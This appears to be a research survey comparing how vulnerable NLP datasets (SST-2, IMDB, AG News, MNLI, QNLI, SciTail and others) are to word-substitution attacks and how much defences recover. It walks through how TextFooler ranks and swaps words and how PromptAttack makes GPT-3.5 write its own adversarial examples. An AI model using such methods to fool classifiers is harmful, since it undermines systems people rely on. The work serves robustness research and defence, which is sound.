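# What determines how hard NLP datasets are to defend against adversarial attack

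## What does it mean for a dataset to be hard to defend?

An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a small change of wording that makes the classifier mislabel a text, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built many such attacks and many defences against them. How much damage the attacks do, and how much of it the defences repair, depends on the dataset, which is the collection of labelled texts used to train and test the model. This may be because some datasets use plainer language than others, express the same label in more varied ways, or pose tasks in which the right answer depends on finer points of meaning. Judging between these explanations first requires a definition of "hard to defend", because the usual measures can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders.

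### The tasks and the datasets

*Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) describes text classification as assigning predefined categories to free text. The categories may be topics, such as sport and business, or opinions. For example, a sentiment classifier should assign a negative label to the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality".

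In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One pair in the MNLI dataset has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, since a lacto-vegetarian eats dairy but may have reasons other than a love of cheese. One of the four annotators who checked the pair chose entailment instead. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) reports that all five labels, the writer's and the four annotators', agreed for only 58.2% of the checked pairs. An attack on an NLI model must leave the correct label unchanged, but people sometimes disagree about what that label is.

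In paraphrase identification, a model also takes two texts but only decides whether they mean the same thing. Research on these tasks repeatedly uses nine datasets. Six of them (SST-2, MRPC, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI) belong to *GLUE*, a widely used collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built from existing data.

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
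| IMDB | sentiment | whole film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | sentences from film reviews | 2 | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | topic | titles and descriptions of news articles | 4 | 43 |
| DBpedia | topic | titles and abstracts from Wikipedia | 14 | 67 |
| QQP | paraphrase | pairs of questions from the website Quora | 2 | 24 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | pairs of sentences from online news | 2 | 46 (one sentence: 22) |
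| QNLI | inference | a question and a Wikipedia sentence that may answer it | 2 | 38 (one sentence: 28) |
| RTE | inference | pairs based on news and Wikipedia | 2 | 54 |
| MNLI | inference | pairs from ten genres of speech and writing | 3 | 32 (hypothesis: 10) |

The lengths are approximate because papers count differently. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) gives an average of 215 words for IMDB reviews, while *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), also the source of the DBpedia figure, gives 292. The differences are proportionally larger for sentence pairs. *ADePT* (2025) gives 31.8 words for MNLI, which is about the combined length of premise and hypothesis. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) gives 10.1 because it counts only the sentence under attack. If an attacker may change only the hypothesis, the smaller number is the right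 one for comparing MNLI's length with IMDB's.

Some of RTE's source material distinguished three relations, but Wang, Singh and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "not entailment". An edit that turns a neutral pair into a contradictory one would therefore change the correct answer in MNLI but not in RTE.

### How a word-substitution attack works

Attackers can alter characters, words or whole sentences (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, 2022). Spelling checkers catch many character-level changes, and paraphrasing whole sentences often shifts their meaning, so much defence research focuses on attacks that replace single words. The best-known of these is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which benchmarks still used in 2025. It is a "black box" attack, meaning that the attacker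 sees the model's answer and confidence but not its inner workings.

Take the film review about the contrived situations again, and suppose that a classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.97. (The confidence figures in this example are invented. The substitutions are the ones TextFooler found against a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model.)

The program begins by ranking the words. It deletes each in turn, queries the model with what remains, and records how far the confidence falls:

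$$I_{w} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

where $F_Y(X)$ is the model's confidence in the original label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If the deletion alone already changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the score. Without "contrived" the confidence might drop to 0.70, without "characters" only to 0.96, so "contrived" goes near the top of the list. Function words such as "the" drop out, since replacing them would wreck the grammar.

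The program then looks for substitutes for the word at the top of the list. It searches the word's fifty nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) designed to place synonyms close together, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For "contrived", these might include "engineered" and "artificial". It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.

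A good synonym can still be wrong in context, so a further filter compares the whole sentence before and after the substitution. The program inserts each candidate, converts both sentences into vectors with a separate language model, and discards the candidate if the vectors are too far apart. In a review that mentions "melrose place", for example, TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on and with "mise" when it was off.

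The program then queries the target model with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the list of words runs out before the label changes. In the example, "engineered" might lower the confidence to 0.74, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" might lower it to 0.55. Replacing "totally" with "fully" then changes the label to positive. The resulting sentence, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality," is still clearly negative to a human reader. Other substitutions can be less harmless, which matters when we compare datasets later.

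TextFooler lowers accuracy mostly because it ranks words to choose which ones to replace. Jin and colleagues tested this on single-sentence film reviews with BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to a task by further training. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the program replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The texts that the rules of an attack allow form its perturbation set. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, count as part of it every text one can make by going through the original word by word and either leaving a word alone or swapping it for one of its listed synonyms. A text of $N$ words, in which word number $i$ has $k_i$ synonyms, therefore has a perturbation set of size

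$$(1 + k_1)(1 + k_2) \cdots (1 + k_N).$$

Bouri and colleagues allow up to eight synonyms per word. If every word of the twelve-word review had eight synonyms, the set would contain $9^{12}$ texts, about 282 billion. But TextFooler made an average of 126 queries per film review of this kind when attacking the recurrent network. A failed attack may therefore have missed an existing adversarial example, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on accuracy against a better attacker.

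### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. In the simplest version, developers attack the training texts and add the altered texts to the training data under their old labels. Another version skips the search for words and shifts the word vectors directly, as in the objective that Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, give:

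$$\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X + \delta), y) \right].$$

The inner part searches for the shift $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ on a text with vectors $X$ and label $y$. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize that worst-case error. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) found that one method of this type took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2 and 10.2 times as long on MRPC.

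Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the model gives its answer. A purifier may rewrite the text itself or clean up the model's internal representation of it. *Subspace Defense* (2024) does the latter. It learns which part of the representation carries the signal from ordinary texts and discards the rest.

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given text, no member of the perturbation set changes the model's answer. The guarantee holds against every search method, however clever, but only for the synonyms that went into the definition of the set. All but one of the certified methods that Li and colleagues surveyed assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which a real defender would not. (How such proofs work, and how they affect comparisons between datasets, belongs with the discussion of attack settings.)

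### Measuring the damage

Suppose a test set has $N$ texts. The model classifies $C$ of them correctly before the attack, and the attack then changes the answer on $S$ of those $C$. The three standard measures are

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{C - S}{N}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{S}{C},$$

where ASR stands for attack success rate. The ASR leaves out texts that the model got wrong from the start. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) gives the reason: otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes would colour the measure of its robustness. The three quantities hang together, since

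$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Wang and Lin report the right-hand side separately as the performance drop rate, but it equals the attack success rate (ASR) whenever all the measurements use the same texts. For example, the accuracy of one of their models on SST-2 falls from 93.36% to 6.59% under attack, a relative drop of 92.94%, which is also the ASR they list for it.

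Because the ASR divides by clean accuracy, it can rank datasets differently from accuracy under attack. For example, a model might score 95% on dataset A before an attack and 45% after it, and 70% and 42% on dataset B. If each dataset has 1,000 texts, the attack overturns 500 of the model's 950 correct answers in A, an ASR of 52.6%, and 280 of 700 in B, an ASR of 40%. A looks better on accuracy under attack and worse on ASR. Both rankings are valid because accuracy under attack measures how often a user would still get a correct answer, while the ASR measures how often the attacker overturns an answer that was correct. It is misleading to compare A's accuracy under attack from one paper with B's ASR from another, or to report either figure without the clean accuracy.

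A program that answers "positive" to every text has an ASR of zero, since no rewording can change its answer. On a sentiment dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, it scores 50% before and after any attack, which beats the model on dataset A by both measures. In MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, always answering "paraphrase" scores 68%. On DBpedia, which has fourteen equally large classes, giving every text the same label scores about 7%. The number and balance of the labels thus set a baseline accuracy that differs between datasets, and a poor classifier can look robust because its accuracy is already near that baseline. For much the same reason, Wang and Lin call it misleading to report robustness scores without the accuracy before the attack.

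Papers also use the same name for measures with different denominators. Bouri and colleagues compute "accuracy under attack" only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, which makes it equal to 1 minus the ASR. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, their defended model has a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an "accuracy under attack" of 90.7%, which would be impossible under the definition above. Counted over all test texts, the second figure would be about 57%. Every rival defence in the same comparison scores lower under attack than before it, which suggests, but does not prove, that the rivals' figures count all texts. If so, the best rival, at 67.3%, would be about ten points ahead of Bouri and colleagues' defence instead of 23 points behind.

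### Vulnerability and defensibility

So far, the model has had either no defence or a fixed one. "Hard to defend" also conflates how much an attack damages an undefended model's performance with how much of that loss a defence recovers.

Go back to the two imaginary datasets. Let a defence raise accuracy under attack from 45% to 70% on A and from 42% to 50% on B, and let clean accuracy stay where it was. The attack had cost the model 50 points on A, and the defence recovers 25 of them, or half. On B the attack had cost 28 points and the defence recovers 8, or 29%. By ASR, A was the more open to attack, and yet it was the easier to defend. In general the recovered share is

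$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack with defence} - \text{accuracy under attack without}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack without}}.$$

Raw gains in points are easier to read, but they favour datasets on which the undefended model's performance fell sharply, because there is more to recover.

How hard a dataset seems to defend can depend on whether one measures the defended model's accuracy under attack or how much accuracy the defence recovers. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 10.3% on IMDB. The strongest defence, a form of adversarial training, raised these figures to 51.5% and 45.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that IMDB is harder to defend, and they point to its much longer texts. The defended model is less accurate on IMDB, but the defence gained slightly more there (35.0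 points against 32.4) and recovered 43% of the lost accuracy on both datasets. IMDB was more vulnerable to begin with, and the defence then helped about equally. The two tests are not quite equivalent, however, since the attacker could change up to 30% of the words in a news item but only 10% in a film review.

From here on, a dataset's vulnerability means the ASR against an undefended model. A dataset is hard to defend when a defence recovers only a small share of the accuracy that the attack removed. The defended model's final accuracy should accompany that share, because a large recovery from near zero can still leave a useless classifier. The comparison of measured results that follows needs both vulnerability and difficulty of defence. Whether plain language, varied wording or fine distinctions of meaning make a dataset hard is primarily a question about defence, so experiments that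 attack only undefended models count there only as evidence about vulnerability. The attempts to predict robustness from training data, and the results on larger language models, mainly concern vulnerability.

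## How much does robustness differ between datasets?

The same attack on the same model can overturn more than 90% of the correct answers on one dataset and fewer than 20% on another. A defence narrows these gaps, but it can also change how the datasets rank by robustness, and the new ranking may depend on the defence. Few studies run the same defences on several datasets under comparable conditions, so the evidence comes mainly from four benchmarks and one study of attack detection.

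### Eight defences on six datasets

Wang and Lin made the widest comparison. Their benchmark covers two datasets of sentences from film reviews (SST-2 and MR), the paraphrase dataset MRPC, an inference dataset built from science questions (SciTail), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense (SIQA and CSQA). SIQA asks about everyday social situations, with three answers to choose from, and CSQA tests general common knowledge, with five. Wang and Lin attacked every test text, whereas many earlier studies attacked only a small sample.

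PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training that shift the word vectors. The other five defences keep the model from becoming too confident as it learns. Flooding-X stops the training error from falling below a set floor. Label smoothing (SLS, with an adversarial variant, ALS) trains the model to give the correct label slightly less than full probability. Temperature scaling (TTSO, and Wang and Lin's own variant TTSO++) divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each label by a temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

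$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature $T$ flattens the predicted probabilities. TTSO trains with $T = 10$, and TTSO++ adds to this half the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures the model's uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the temperature never exceeds 10.35. The two methods are therefore almost identical, and the gaps of one to four points between them in the table may be little more than variation between training runs.

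The table shows results under TextFooler for RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT and the only model that Wang and Lin tested on all six datasets. All figures are percentages. The ASR for the first four datasets and the recovered shares in the last row are calculated from Wang and Lin's figures.

| | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | SIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 93.8 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 71.2 | 59.9 |
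| ASR, no defence | 92 | 92 | 93 | 54 | 19 | 19 |
| **Accuracy under attack** | | | | | | |
| No defence | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 48.2 |
| PGD | 8.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 43.3 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| FreeLB | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 44.2 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
| TAVAT | 9.2 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 46.4 | 62.3 | 48.5 |
| Flooding-X | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 43.3 | 58.0 | 47.4 |
| SLS | 11.6 | 20.8 | 9.2 | 45.6 | 59.8 | 48.5 |
| ALS | 23.5 | 17.1 | 10.6 | 44.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 |
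| TTSO | 45.6 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| TTSO++ | 48.9 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 50.9 |
| Lost accuracy recovered by TTSO++ | 48 | 45 | 55 | 21 | 38 | 23 |

Without a defence, the tasks that seem to need the most reasoning were the least vulnerable. For the two commonsense tests, SIQA and CSQA, this may be due more to the set-up than to the task, because the attack probably had few words to change in their questions. A successful TextFooler attack took an average of only 16 queries on SIQA and 12 on CSQA, compared with 91 to 152 on the other four datasets in a separate test with a newer model, BGE-M3. The recovered shares for SIQA and CSQA are also sensitive to small changes, because the attack removed so little accuracy. On CSQA, one extra point of accuracy under attack would raise the share by almost nine points.

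Among the other four datasets, SciTail was by far the least vulnerable to TextFooler, but TTSO++ recovered only a fifth of the accuracy lost on it, compared with about half on the other three. Wang and Lin repeated the test with three other models and with a second attack, TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word substitutions. In all eight combinations of model and attack, TTSO++ recovered the smallest share of lost accuracy on SciTail. MRPC was the most vulnerable of the four in every combination, and TTSO++ recovered the largest share on it in seven.

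SST-2 and MR pose the same task on the same kind of text, so the difference between them is a useful baseline for judging such gaps. Their recovered shares under TTSO++ differ by one to eight points across the eight combinations. Under TextFooler, SciTail's share is 21 to 30 points below that of the next lowest dataset, well beyond that range. Under TextBugger the gap is only 3 to 12 points, so the evidence of a real difference is much weaker.

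How hard a dataset is to defend depends on the defence, since SciTail was the hardest of the four datasets to defend with temperature scaling but the easiest with TAVAT. With RoBERTa, TAVAT recovered only 7% of the lost accuracy on SciTail, 5% on MRPC, 2% on SST-2 and none on MR. With BERT, it recovered 16% on SciTail and at most 8% on the others.

On MRPC, defenses recover a large share of the accuracy lost to attack, but the defended models are still poor classifiers. The best one in the benchmark scored 55% under attack, less than a program that always answers "paraphrase" would score.

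Wang and Lin chose their datasets for "diversity in task complexity and linguistic phenomena", but they do not say why the results differ between datasets. They explain the results in terms of the defences, arguing, for example, that temperature scaling does well because it corrects overconfidence.

### News, reviews and questions

In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared defences on AG News, IMDB and QNLI. Their own method is a form of purification applied to the model's internal representation. They train a classifier with an existing defence and freeze it. They then add random noise to the vectors that the classifier computes for ordinary texts, and train one extra layer to predict that noise. When a new text arrives, the system makes ten noisy copies of its vectors, removes the predicted noise in five steps, averages the copies and classifies the result.

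They compared this with several older defences. InfoBERT, FreeLB++ and EarlyRobust change how the model is trained, ATINTER uses a second language model to rewrite the text, and RSMI combines random noise with word masking. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler in per cent and, in brackets, the share of lost accuracy that each defence recovered.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
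| None | 10.2 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
| InfoBERT | 35.5 (30) | 29.2 (25) | 27.8 (9) |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7 (53) | 44.2 (43) | 45.6 (35) |
| EarlyRobust | 35.6 (30) | 49.7 (49) | 24.3 (4) |
| ATINTER | 68.0 (69) | 25.0 (20) | 43.0 (31) |
| RSMI | 52.6 (50) | 60.0 (61) | 35.2 (20) |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 84.5 (88) | 82.1 (87) | 66.7 (65) |
| DiffuseDef with RSMI | 82.7 (86) | 80.9 (86) | 55.5 (49) |

Undefended BERT was least vulnerable to TextFooler on QNLI, with an attack success rate of 76%, compared with 89% on AG News and 92% on IMDB. But QNLI was the hardest dataset to defend with every method except ATINTER. The pattern was the same when Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa and TextFooler with two other attacks. Across the six combinations of model and attack, DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ recovered 57 to 66% of the lost accuracy on QNLI and 81 to 90% on the other two datasets.

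QNLI, like SciTail, is an inference dataset on which the undefended model holds up fairly well and the strongest defence helps least. This could be an artefact of the model already surviving the easy attacks, which leaves the defence only the difficult ones, and it will recover a smaller share of those. The RoBERTa results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With RoBERTa, AG News was less vulnerable than QNLI (an ASR of 64% against 71%), yet DiffuseDef recovered 85% of the loss on AG News and 57% on QNLI.

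The comparison of AG News with IMDB depends more on the defence. Of the eleven defences in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, five recovered a larger share on AG News, five recovered a larger share on IMDB, and the best recovered the same share on both. SAFER, which averages the model's answers over randomly reworded copies of the text, recovered 17% on AG News and 36% on IMDB. Adding attacked texts to the training data recovered 26% on AG News and 11% on IMDB. Final accuracy under attack was lower on IMDB for nine of the eleven defences, but undefended BERT had also started lower there.

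DiffuseDef's similar accuracy on AG News and IMDB also gives way to a large gap under an attack that uses more information about the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran two "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's parameters. Under one of them, SemAttack, the model with DiffuseDef and a FreeLB-type defence kept 68.1% accuracy on AG News and 28.2% on IMDB. They did not report white-box results for QNLI.

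Results can also differ between laboratories. The two benchmarks put the same limits on the attacker for AG News and IMDB, and both attack 1,000 random test texts. But undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler on AG News in the 2021 benchmark and 10.2% in the later one. A difference of five or ten points between two datasets therefore means little if the figures come from different papers.

### One purifier on six GLUE tasks

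Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, tested a purifier called LLAMOS on models that follow plain-language instructions instead of being trained on each task. The main target was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has long since been replaced. LLAMOS is a language model prompted to rewrite the text before the target model classifies it. Its prompt contains a description of the task and a warning that an attacker may have altered the text. It also includes instructions to keep the meaning, change as few characters as possible, correct clear spelling errors and remove redundant symbols.

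The attack was PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) designed in *An LLM can Fool Itself*. It uses the target model to write its own adversarial examples. The prompt contains the text, its correct label and an instruction to write a version that keeps the meaning but receives a different label. It also includes one of nine instructions for how to change the text, such as replacing up to two words with synonyms, changing up to two letters or paraphrasing the sentence. A filter rejects versions that stray too far from the original. The variant in the table tries all nine instructions and counts as successful if any of them works.

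If the purifier leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the recovered share follows directly from the two attack success rates:

$$R = \frac{\text{ASR without defence} - \text{ASR with defence}}{\text{ASR without defence}}.$$

| Task | ASR without LLAMOS (%) | ASR with LLAMOS (%) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 56.00 | 23.77 | 58 |
| MNLI, matched (inference) | 44.00 | 17.66 | 60 |
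| MNLI, mismatched (inference) | 43.51 | 5.65 | 87 |
| QNLI (inference) | 40.39 | under 12 | over 70 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 37.03 | 16.11 | 56 |
| RTE (inference) | 34.30 | 8.91 | 74 |

Sentiment analysis (SST-2), arguably the simplest of these tasks, had the highest attack success rate both before and after the defence. Its recovered share, though, was about the same as for QQP and the matched half of MNLI.

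The two MNLI test sets pose the same task, so comparing them is a way to check these numbers. The matched set draws on the same genres as MNLI's training data and the mismatched set on other genres, but this should matter little here because Lin and Zhao did not train GPT-3.5 on MNLI. The rates for the two sets differ by half a point without the purifier and by twelve points with it. The recovered shares differ by 27 points. The task cannot explain this gap, which is almost as wide as the range of about 31 points across all six tasks.

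Small samples probably account for much of this. The six clean accuracies correspond to 125, 103, 97, 85, 85 and 92 correct answers out of 128, so Lin and Zhao apparently used 128 texts per task. Each ASR would then rest on 85 to 125 texts, so a figure like SST-2's 23.77% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. With that margin, SST-2 can't be distinguished from the matched half of MNLI, but it can be from RTE and the mismatched half.

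The size of the fall is also uncertain. The rates without LLAMOS are identical to those Xu and colleagues published for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but Lin and Zhao ran their own tests on the June version. Some of the apparent benefit may come from the change of model.

SST-2's first place also depends on the kind of edit. When Xu and colleagues used only the synonym instruction, the ASR on SST-2 was 1.4%, the lowest of the six datasets. When they let the model add up to two neutral words, it was 21.7%, compared with at most 10.4% on the other datasets. Adding meaningless handles such as "@fasuv3" to the end of the sentence had a similar result. When they attacked two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, SST-2 did not come first in any of the four comparisons that used PromptAttack.

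Some of these additions express sentiment themselves. In one of Lin and Zhao's examples, the attacker appended a sad emoticon to "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie". The purifier didn't remove it, and GPT-3.5 classified the review as negative. An emoticon matters more for judging sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Once the prompt described this type of attack, accuracy against edits that add characters to the end of a sentence rose from 89.06% to 97.66%. SST-2's high remaining ASR may therefore reflect an incomplete prompt as much as a property of the dataset.

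### Detecting attacks

A system can also try to recognise attacked texts and refuse to classify them. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, tested this with nine attacks on SST-2, AG News and IMDB, using BERT and RoBERTa. Their detector measures how typical a text is of the label the model gave it. It represents the text as a point among the training texts with that label, divides the space with many random boundaries, and averages the share of those training texts that fall on the same side as the new one. A low average marks the text as an outlier and a likely attack.

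Attacks were harder to detect on SST-2 than on the other two datasets. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random clean text as more typical than a random attacked one, and for one attack this score was over 15 points lower on SST-2. Results on SST-2 also varied widely between attacks. When Colombo and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of attacked texts, it wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the clean texts for one attack and more than 70% for another. On IMDB, choosing a different sample of clean texts could change this false-alarm rate by over 30 points.

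SST-2 and IMDB both involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so the task alone cannot explain why detection was harder on SST-2. The most obvious difference between the datasets is text length.

### Which orderings recur?

The most consistent pattern is that BERT-family models lost relatively little accuracy to TextFooler on the inference datasets SciTail and QNLI. The strongest defence in each benchmark also recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy on these datasets than on the others, excluding the commonsense tests. LLAMOS did not follow this pattern, recovering more on RTE and QNLI than on SST-2. But its experiments used a different model, attack and defence, so it is impossible to say which of these matters.

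Paraphrase datasets do not rank consistently in vulnerability. MRPC was the most vulnerable of the four classification datasets in Wang and Lin's benchmark, while QQP was among the least vulnerable in Xu and colleagues' tests. Rankings of sentiment datasets also vary. SST-2 was the most vulnerable dataset for GPT-3.5 under PromptAttack, but MRPC and MR were slightly more vulnerable than SST-2 under TextFooler.

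Studies disagree about how much the model matters. Colombo and colleagues found that attack success depended strongly on the dataset and only marginally on whether the model was BERT or RoBERTa. But when Li, Zhou and colleagues switched from BERT to RoBERTa, an undefended model's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 10.2% to 34.1%, and AG News went from being more vulnerable than QNLI to being less vulnerable.

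The choice of datasets limits these findings. In the original TextFooler experiments of 2019, Jin and colleagues included a fake news dataset. All three models they tested kept much higher accuracy under attack on it than on the four other classification datasets. None of the later benchmarks above includes that dataset.

### Three hypotheses

These benchmarks measure differences between datasets, but none was designed to explain them. Li and colleagues suggested that text length probably explains the gap between AG News and IMDB. Three other explanations concern a dataset's language and what its task demands. All three are hypotheses about what happens when everything else stays equal.

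One hypothesis is that a dataset is easier to defend if its language is simple, with short sentences, simple syntax and common words. Models are supposedly trained on common words, and their common synonyms, in many contexts, so a reworded plain sentence should still resemble sentences they have learned to classify. The original wording should also be easier for a purifier to guess. The LLAMOS result for SST-2 does not fit this hypothesis well, because the dataset has short sentences but still kept the highest ASR. Wang and Lin considered variety of language when choosing their datasets, but they did not measure simplicity or test its effect.

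**Diversity of expression.** A dataset is diverse if it expresses the same label in many different wordings. Diversity could help the defender, because a model trained on a hundred ways to say that a film is dull may rely less on any one word and is more likely to have seen an attacker's synonym. It could also hurt, because the same number of training texts has to cover more wordings. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) suggests that models may find small training sets of diverse and challenging examples hard to learn from. It studied inference examples that people had written to fool a model. These were more diverse than ordinary examples, as measured by counts of distinct words and word pairs, and also longer and more complex in syntax. The paper's suggestion is about learning, so applying it to defence is a further inference. It also implies that the effect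 of diversity may depend on how much training data there is.

**Semantic task complexity.** The third hypothesis is that a dataset is harder to defend if the correct label depends on combining and comparing meanings. In a long negative review, many words indicate the label, so it stays the same if any one of them is lost. In inference, one word can decide the answer. In MNLI's neutral pair about the lacto-vegetarian who enjoys cheese, for example, replacing "lacto-vegetarian" with "vegan" produces a contradiction. A defence that teaches the model to ignore small changes of wording will therefore teach it to ignore some that matter. Wang and Lin selected datasets of varying task complexity but did not propose this mechanism. The small recovered shares on SciTail and QNLI fit the hypothesis, but MRPC, which also requires comparing two sentences, had the largest share in most of their tests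 of TTSO++.

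## How much of the difference comes from the attack and the scoring?

The three hypotheses compare datasets as if the attacker had the same chance on each. But an attack program can be stronger on long texts than on short ones. On some tasks, its edits also change the correct answer, and a model that gives the new correct answer then counts as fooled. Either effect could make two datasets look different even if a model were equally robust on both.

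### Text length

Suppose that every replaceable word has $k$ substitutes and that the attacker may change at most $m$ words. A text with $n$ replaceable words then has

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j} k^j$$

versions, including the original. With five substitutes per word and at most two changes, a text with 10 replaceable words has 1 + 50 + 1,125 = 1,176 versions, and a text with 100 has 124,251. The longer text has about a hundred times as many because the number of pairs of words grows roughly with the square of the length.

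Many experiments limit the share of words that an attacker may change, not the number. A 20% limit still allows two changes in the shorter text but twenty in the longer one, which then has about $5 \times 10^{34}$ versions.

Attackers seem to need little of this freedom. When Jin and colleagues attacked a recurrent network on IMDB, TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words, or about 11 words in a review of average length. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reports that TextFooler changes about 9 words out of 39 against BERT on AG News. The attack in *TextDecepter* (2020) changes fewer than seven words per IMDB review on average, although it uses only the model's predicted label and not its confidence. The target models differ, but the number of changes needed hardly seems to grow with text length.

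A single percentage limit is loose for a film review and tight for a news item. Ten per cent allows about 21 word changes in an average IMDB review, twice as many as TextFooler made, but only four in an AG News item, fewer than half as many as TextFooler made there. The 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues reduced this imbalance by setting a higher percentage limit for AG News, which allowed about 13 word changes, compared with about 21 on IMDB.

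Limits on queries work in the opposite direction, by protecting long texts. TextFooler makes between two and eight queries per word on average, so its total rises almost in proportion to length. For a 1,000-word text, it needs 1,000 queries to rank the words before it makes the first substitution. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) stopped every attack after 3,000 queries or two hours and counted unfinished attacks as failures. Such limits reduce the computation an experiment needs, but they may be one reason why TextFooler and four other attacks failed on texts of more than 1,000 words in the attack collection *TCAB* (2022).

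Similarity thresholds can favour either the attacker or the defender. If the filter compares whole texts, one bad substitute barely changes the vector of a 200-word review, so the filter is more likely to accept it there than in a ten-word sentence. Chiang and Lee confirmed that similarity scores are higher for whole texts than for extracts. TextFooler reduces this bias by comparing only the changed word and the seven words on either side of it. But these local comparisons can miss many small shifts in meaning that add up over a long text.

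A long review also tends to contain many words that indicate its label, but these protect a model only if it uses them. Li, Zhou and colleagues grouped IMDB reviews by length, so the task and the source of the texts stayed the same. TextFooler succeeded more often on longer reviews against every defence but one. On reviews of more than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), models trained with InfoBERT and FreeLB++ withstood almost no attacks. The exception was RSMI, which hides words at random and did better on longer reviews. A model that classifies texts with missing words must use whichever clues remain, and a long review has more of them.

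*TextBugger* (2018) found that text length had little effect on the success of its attacks on commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's. But its texts had at most 200 words, so it did not test the lengths at which the IMDB defences collapsed.

Text length is not the only cause, since results differ widely even between datasets with texts of similar length. Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler on 200 texts each from IMDB (231 words on average), SpamAssassin (spam and non-spam emails, 228 words) and LUN (reliable and unreliable news, 270 words). With FreeLB, the ASR was 89% on IMDB, 47% on SpamAssassin and 10% on LUN. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error. The low ASR on LUN also fits the 2019 TextFooler experiments, in which models were unusually robust on fake news.

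### Are the substitutes really synonyms?

Chiang and Lee examined PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense. In 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, PWWS replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in that sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not in "I highly recommend it". Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

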